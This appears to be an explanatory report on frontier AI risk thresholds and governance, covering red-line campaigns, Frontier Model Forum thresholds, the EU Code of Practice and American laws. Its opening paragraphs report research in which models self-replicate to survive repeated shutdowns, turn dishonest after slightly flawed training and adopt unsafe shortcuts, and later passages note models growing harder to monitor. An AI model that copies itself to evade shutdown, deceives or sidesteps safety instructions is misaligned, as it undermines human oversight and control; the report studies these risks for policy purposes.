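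Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added a test in which an automated process repeatedly shuts down the service that the model has to keep running. The model can often succeed only by setting up an independent copy elsewhere. The result is hard to interpret because setting up the copy is both good performance of the assigned job and a sign of danger.

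The February 2026 version covers 13 newer models. It found that recent reasoning models were considerably more persuasive than their predecessors. In separate experiments, training a model on data that was only 1% to 5% flawed could make it dishonest in unrelated areas. AI agents that learned from their own experience adopted unsafe shortcuts, and safety reminders in their instructions only partly prevented this. These results are already becoming outdated, as AI Safety in China reported in August 2026 that the indices on Concordia AI's own risk monitor had risen severalfold.

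### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025, CeSIA and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the United Nations General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people signed, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who later proposed the perplexity limits. The signatories asked governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

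The campaign does not endorse a particular list of red lines, but one of its examples would prohibit developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This wording omits the Beijing statement's reference to "assistance", which removes one ambiguity, but it still doesn't specify where the copy must run or what the system must do to create it.

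The organisers' plan for 2026 was more modest than the headline demand. They hoped the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance would define verifiable red lines in July. By the end of the year, either a General Assembly resolution would invite treaty negotiations or a group of willing governments would start them. A treaty would come later, with an independent body to check compliance, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

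In the campaign's first six months, the organisers held six workshops in five countries and spoke to diplomats from more than twenty. They report that participants at every workshop named the same six areas of danger, including loss of control. They also point to a 2026 summit at which Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the need for guardrails on AI. These are signs of interest, but none is the agreement the campaign asked for. Naming the same areas is also much easier than agreeing on what counts as crossing a line within them.

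### Whether a prohibition avoids the need for estimates

Supporters of red lines don't have to calculate how likely a disaster is, which is an advantage for self-replication because there are no past cases from which to estimate a rate. Even for computer worms, which have a history, survey groups' estimates of the yearly risk differed by a factor of nine. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares AI red lines with the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, whose supporters considered some risks intolerable at any level. Replication may also be hard to reverse, since people would have to find and disable every copy. The Global Call's organisers say that rival governments can agree on a few disasters to avoid even when they agree on little else.

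The main objection is that nobody can enforce a red line without an agreed test. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspection body, which has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such body, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. Inspectors of AI would face a further difficulty, because a model may show the ability to self-replicate only with the right instructions and tools.

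Any test of ability also reintroduces probability, because someone has to decide whether one success in ten attempts is enough, and how realistic the setting must be. If developers carry the burden of proof, as the Beijing signatories wanted, they also have to show that a model failed because it can't replicate itself. As with AISI's cyber tests, a run of failures can't rule out the ability. GPT-5.1 failed all 85 of its attempts in Palisade's experiment, but that result is still compatible with a success rate as high as 4%. Regulators could avoid estimating the harm from replication, but they would still have to decide how much doubt to accept about whether a model can do it.

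A broad prohibition would also come too late for models people have already downloaded. It might cover many useful AI agents, because installing software on a server is ordinary technical work. Governments could instead prohibit the act of spreading to computers without their owners' permission. That would be easier to define and would not restrict useful agents, but investigators could establish a breach only after the copies existed. A yellow line based on tests such as Palisade's could give earlier warning, provided governments agreed on the test and on what a developer must do when its model passes.

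## Industry and legal attempts at one standard

Governments have not yet agreed on red lines or on tests for them. The leading developers have looked for common definitions through their own industry body, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to regulate the frameworks that developers write.

### The Frontier Model Forum's four kinds of threshold

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In February 2025, the Frontier Model Forum sorted thresholds into four kinds:

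| Kind | What it limits | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Computing used in training | Easy to measure | Misses small dangerous models and catches large harmless ones |
| Capability | A specified ability | Closer to risk than compute, and easier to measure than risk | Ignores how people will use the model |
| Outcome | A harmful scenario the model could make possible | Refers to real harm | Realistic scenarios are hard to define and test |
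| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Most direct | Nobody can estimate it reliably yet |

The Frontier Model Forum considers capability thresholds a workable compromise, and its members mostly use them. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how they apply two thresholds in sequence. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released the model without extra safeguards. Once a model crosses it, the developer applies an "acceptable deployment threshold" and judges whether the risk remaining with safeguards in place is low enough.

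OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release, while Anthropic withheld the less capable Claude Mythos Preview from the general public. The two companies could have made different release decisions even with a common capability threshold.

These decisions also depend on what a developer compares its model with. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, is consistent, but the Forum thinks companies may be unable to keep to it if rivals release similar models with weaker protection. A moving baseline allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", as in the earlier example of three successive models. Microsoft's baseline includes models that anyone can download, and Meta's includes other frontier models. Google says its use of its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

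The Forum suggests that developers could promise to be at least as strict as the industry currently is, and share enough information about their safeguards to make this possible. This would discourage any one company from being less strict than the rest, but it would not stop them all from lowering their standards together.

### What the biology and cyber papers leave open

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes a consensus on one threshold. A model crosses it if, compared with other available resources, it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes two thresholds for cyberattacks: significantly helping people with little expertise, and carrying out whole attacks without human intervention.

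Each company still decides what "significant" means, and the Forum concedes that this makes thresholds hard to compare. In biology, members have not settled on a baseline, and they fully agree only that help for unskilled people is important. In cyber, they have not agreed what "state of the art" security is, although several of their thresholds refer to well-defended targets. The frameworks also contain little about highly skilled attackers, who the Forum thinks may be able to do the most harm.

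The companies have not agreed on evidence either. The Forum recommends weighing several tests together but considers it unclear which combination is enough. Its cyber paper has a partial list of nine public benchmarks that members cite in their reports. Only two, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, are listed under more than one company, each under three of the six. Models have since saturated Cybench, and SWE-bench Verified tests ordinary software repair. Companies also give their models different tools and instructions during tests, so even scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable.

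The Forum suggests deciding which models need close study by first filtering them by training compute and then comparing each model with a reference model. But a filter set at 10^26 operations, the level used in the American laws, would have exempted most of Anthropic's 2026 models from further study.

The agreement can also change quickly. The cyber paper, dated 13 February 2026, lists Anthropic's "cyber operations" category among the members' thresholds, but Anthropic dropped the category eleven days later. As of early September, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed no newer paper on thresholds.

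### What the EU Code requires

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which means large-scale harm from the most capable models. The law presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A voluntary code gives providers one way to show that they meet these duties. As Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a company that signs the safety chapter agrees to the following process:

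1. **Identify the risks** and write scenarios for each. Four dangers are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation.
2. **Analyse each risk** with evaluations and risk modelling that are at least state of the art, then estimate the probability and severity of harm.
3. **Set risk tiers**. These must be measurable and based on capabilities, though companies may add other measures such as risk estimates. The model must not yet have reached at least one tier for each danger.
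4. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable**, leaving a safety margin for errors in testing, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail.
5. **Proceed only if it is**. Otherwise the company must add safeguards, and restrict or withdraw the model where necessary, before assessing it again.
6. **Justify the decision** in a report to the EU's AI Office before release. The report must include the results of the risk modelling and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

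The safety margin can lower a threshold considerably. In the invented fraud case, the threshold was a 47% success rate at persuading employees. If real performance can be 20% better than in tests, and the developer expects another 10% improvement before the next test, it should act at 0.47 ÷ (1.2 × 1.1), or about 36%. A company that allowed for a 5% testing error and no improvement would act at 45%. Both would have to justify their margins, but the Code doesn't specify a size.

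It also doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies choose the level themselves but have to define it beforehand, so they can't adjust it just before a release. They may also express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate", which keeps much of the vagueness of existing frameworks. METR has written a template with example wording for a cyber tier, but developers can change it.

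Even so, the Code would require changes to several frameworks described earlier. Google DeepMind would need to tie its outcome-based cyber threshold to a measurable capability. Anthropic, as a signatory, would need to include a cyber tier in the framework it gives the AI Office, though its public policy has none. Astra has already reached OpenAI's highest cyber level, so OpenAI would need to add a higher one. Outsiders may not be able to see how the companies handle these requirements, because only the AI Office is sure to receive the unredacted frameworks.

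### European enforcement in late 2026

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that have not signed must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way, and signing is not conclusive proof of compliance.

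The duties took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It can also demand documents and corrective measures (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

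The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

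In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. An open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and the Swiss group Pour Demain urged the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers report about their own models (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

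That will take expert staff. The chairs who drafted the Code recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, in a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had expected the strictest duties to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could exceed the compute threshold within a few years. The AI Office now has a lead scientific adviser and a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

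The AI Office also needs better methods, because the Code requires risk modelling without explaining how to do it. It has commissioned a consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, to work on chemical and biological risk, with SaferAI leading the risk modelling. SaferAI's human and simulated experts differed widely on ransomware, even though cybercrime leaves far more data than bioterrorism, which suggests that modelling chemical and biological risk will be hard.

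The consortium's methods could become a common standard without a new law. Signatories must use risk modelling that is at least state of the art, so a method the AI Office accepted would be hard for them to ignore. They would still choose their own limits, but their risk estimates would be more alike.

### American laws that enforce a company's own promises

California's SB 53 requires frontier model developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company defines thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law doesn't set a shared capability threshold. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

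New York's amended RAISE Act follows the same approach, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version enacted in December 2025 went further and barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was a sort of common limit, though it didn't define "unreasonable" numerically, and the amended version that Governor Hochul signed in March removed it.

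| | EU Act and Code | SB 53 | RAISE, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Must it be measurable? | Yes, for the four compulsory dangers | No | No |
| Must the developer hold back a model whose risk it finds unacceptable? | Yes | Only if its framework requires this | Only if its framework requires this |
| Highest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

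For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

Penalising companies for broken promises makes their frameworks more credible, but it also rewards vague promises. Suppose one company promises not to release a model that scores above 47% in a fraud trial, and another promises to "consider further measures" above that score. If both release a model that scores 50%, only the first has clearly broken its promise. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

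SB 53 leaves room for common standards. Each framework must describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If developers or a standards body agreed on a shared threshold, companies would have to explain publicly how they had taken account of it.

### Where the vocabularies fail to match

International standards for managing risk already exist. In October 2025, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared them with the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They found that the two traditions often use similar words for different things:

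| Term | In risk management standards | In developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | "Effect of uncertainty on objectives" in one standard; probability and severity of harm in another | Often undefined; OpenAI refers to the risk a model adds to a baseline |
| Risk identification | A procedure for finding risks | Usually a list of risks chosen in advance |
| Evaluation | Comparing an estimated risk with the limit | Testing what a model can do |
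| Risk criteria | Terms for judging how much a risk matters, based on likelihood and consequences | Mostly capability thresholds, with no stated likelihood |

An auditor trained on the standards could therefore misread a company's statement that its "evaluation" is complete. In the standards, the word means comparing a risk with a limit, while in a company's framework it may mean only testing the model. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies rarely explain how they use test results to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm.

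Aviation regulators set the kind of limit the standards describe. They require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. The same limit can apply to an engine and a control system. In AI frameworks, by contrast, it is unclear whether the fourth level for weapons and the fourth level for automated research represent the same amount of risk.

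Ziosi and colleagues want future standards to combine the two traditions. Developers have ideas the general standards lack, such as a quick test that triggers a deeper one. The general standards would require companies to justify their thresholds and state what risk remains after safeguards.

### Whether to harmonise now

The Forum admits in its own papers that undefined words make it hard to compare companies, which supports the case for comparability. But developers have reached different verdicts on similar biological thresholds, which suggests that common wording would not be enough. Anterola and colleagues therefore include a shared measurement in their proposal.

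Independent auditors could use such measurements immediately if companies gave them access. Anthropic's redactions in METR's review show that even a cooperative company may keep the most useful evidence from the public. A standard can specify what auditors should look for, but companies don't have to show it to them unless a contract or law requires it.

The Forum's doubts about fixed baselines support Anterola and colleagues' argument that a common minimum would reduce the pressure to weaken safeguards. However, it would do so only if the main competitors accepted it. None of the Forum's six members is a Chinese developer, and Meta has not signed the EU Code.

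Adopting a common standard too early could lock in immature measures. Ziosi and colleagues note that the International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards every five years, whereas Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The Code's chairs proposed reviews about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Even that may be too slow for individual tests, since AISI's first network went from unbeaten to too easy for the leading models within eight months. A standard could avoid this problem by specifying the harm, the burden of proof and the method, and leaving a technical body to replace tests as they become outdated.

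Companies might also settle on the weakest definition. For example, Anterola and colleagues' common threshold for automated research takes effect later than Anthropic's own. They reply that companies may always be stricter. But in California, a stricter promise brings a greater risk of penalties, so the law would work better if it also penalised companies for missing the minimum.

Kaplan warned that developers would game a perplexity limit, and his warning applies to any shared test. The Forum notes that benchmark material can also get into training data by accident. A public body could run secret tests and replace them regularly, but then outside researchers couldn't repeat them.

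Some details of dangerous tests have to stay secret because they could help an attacker, like the reasoning Righetti withheld. Under the Code, the AI Office receives at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and EU law protects confidential material. This lets regulators check the evidence without publishing it, although everyone else has to trust the regulators.

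These objections apply much more strongly to a permanent pass mark on one benchmark than to common definitions and reporting. Companies could agree now on what baseline to use, how to report uncertainty and what evidence is enough to rule out that a model has reached a threshold. But better tests will not settle how much risk to accept.

### Who should set the number

Suppose a government wanted to limit the yearly chance that AI helps cause an engineered epidemic. Righetti's central values give the uplift among STEM graduates that would reach each limit, if nothing else changed:

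| Added chance of an epidemic per year | Uplift that reaches the limit |
|---|---|
| 1%, or once in 100 years | 32 points |
| 0.1%, or once in 1,000 years | 3.2 points |
| 0.01%, or once in 10,000 years | 0.3 points |

Researchers can calculate the right-hand column and argue about its assumptions, but their expertise doesn't determine which row to choose. The choice depends on how people weigh a small chance of mass death against benefits such as new medicines, and on who would bear the risk.

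Developers know their models best and currently make this choice. But they also profit from releasing models, and most of the people at risk have no say in their decisions. The Forum accepts that companies should not make the final decision, and that determining the acceptable balance of risk and benefit requires public debate and suitable institutions. This position is close to that of Koessler and colleagues, who prefer that regulators decide.

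A public authority is also the only body that can limit the total risk from all companies, because each company controls only its own share. If each of ten companies is allowed to add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, together they could add up to about 1 percentage point. The actual increase would probably be smaller, because an attacker needs only one model.

Governments also disagree. The UK's risk register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people, while California's law sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Neither definition sets a tolerable probability for such an event. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining "unacceptable" risk, with tiers based on expected harm, would force people to decide how much risk they will accept. Politicians may have good reason to avoid that decision,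 since any number above zero means publicly accepting some chance of deaths.

Letting researchers set the threshold would avoid the political difficulty but hide the value judgement. Even the seemingly technical choice between a median and an average can decide whether a model passes. The group of experts is also small, and their roles overlap. Marta Ziosi, who led the Oxford memo, was a vice-chair for the EU Code. SaferAI staff co-wrote the memo, and the organisation has campaigned for active enforcement while leading risk modelling for the AI Office's consortium. This overlap is a reason for the experts to publish their assumptions and for someone else to choose the threshold, though it doesn't make their work wrong.

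Even with the work divided this way, a trial of realistic size can't reliably detect an uplift much below ten points. A government that chose either of the two stricter limits in the table therefore couldn't confirm directly that a model complied. It would have to rely more on risk models and expert judgement, require safeguards whenever the evidence was inconclusive, or accept a looser limit that a trial could test.
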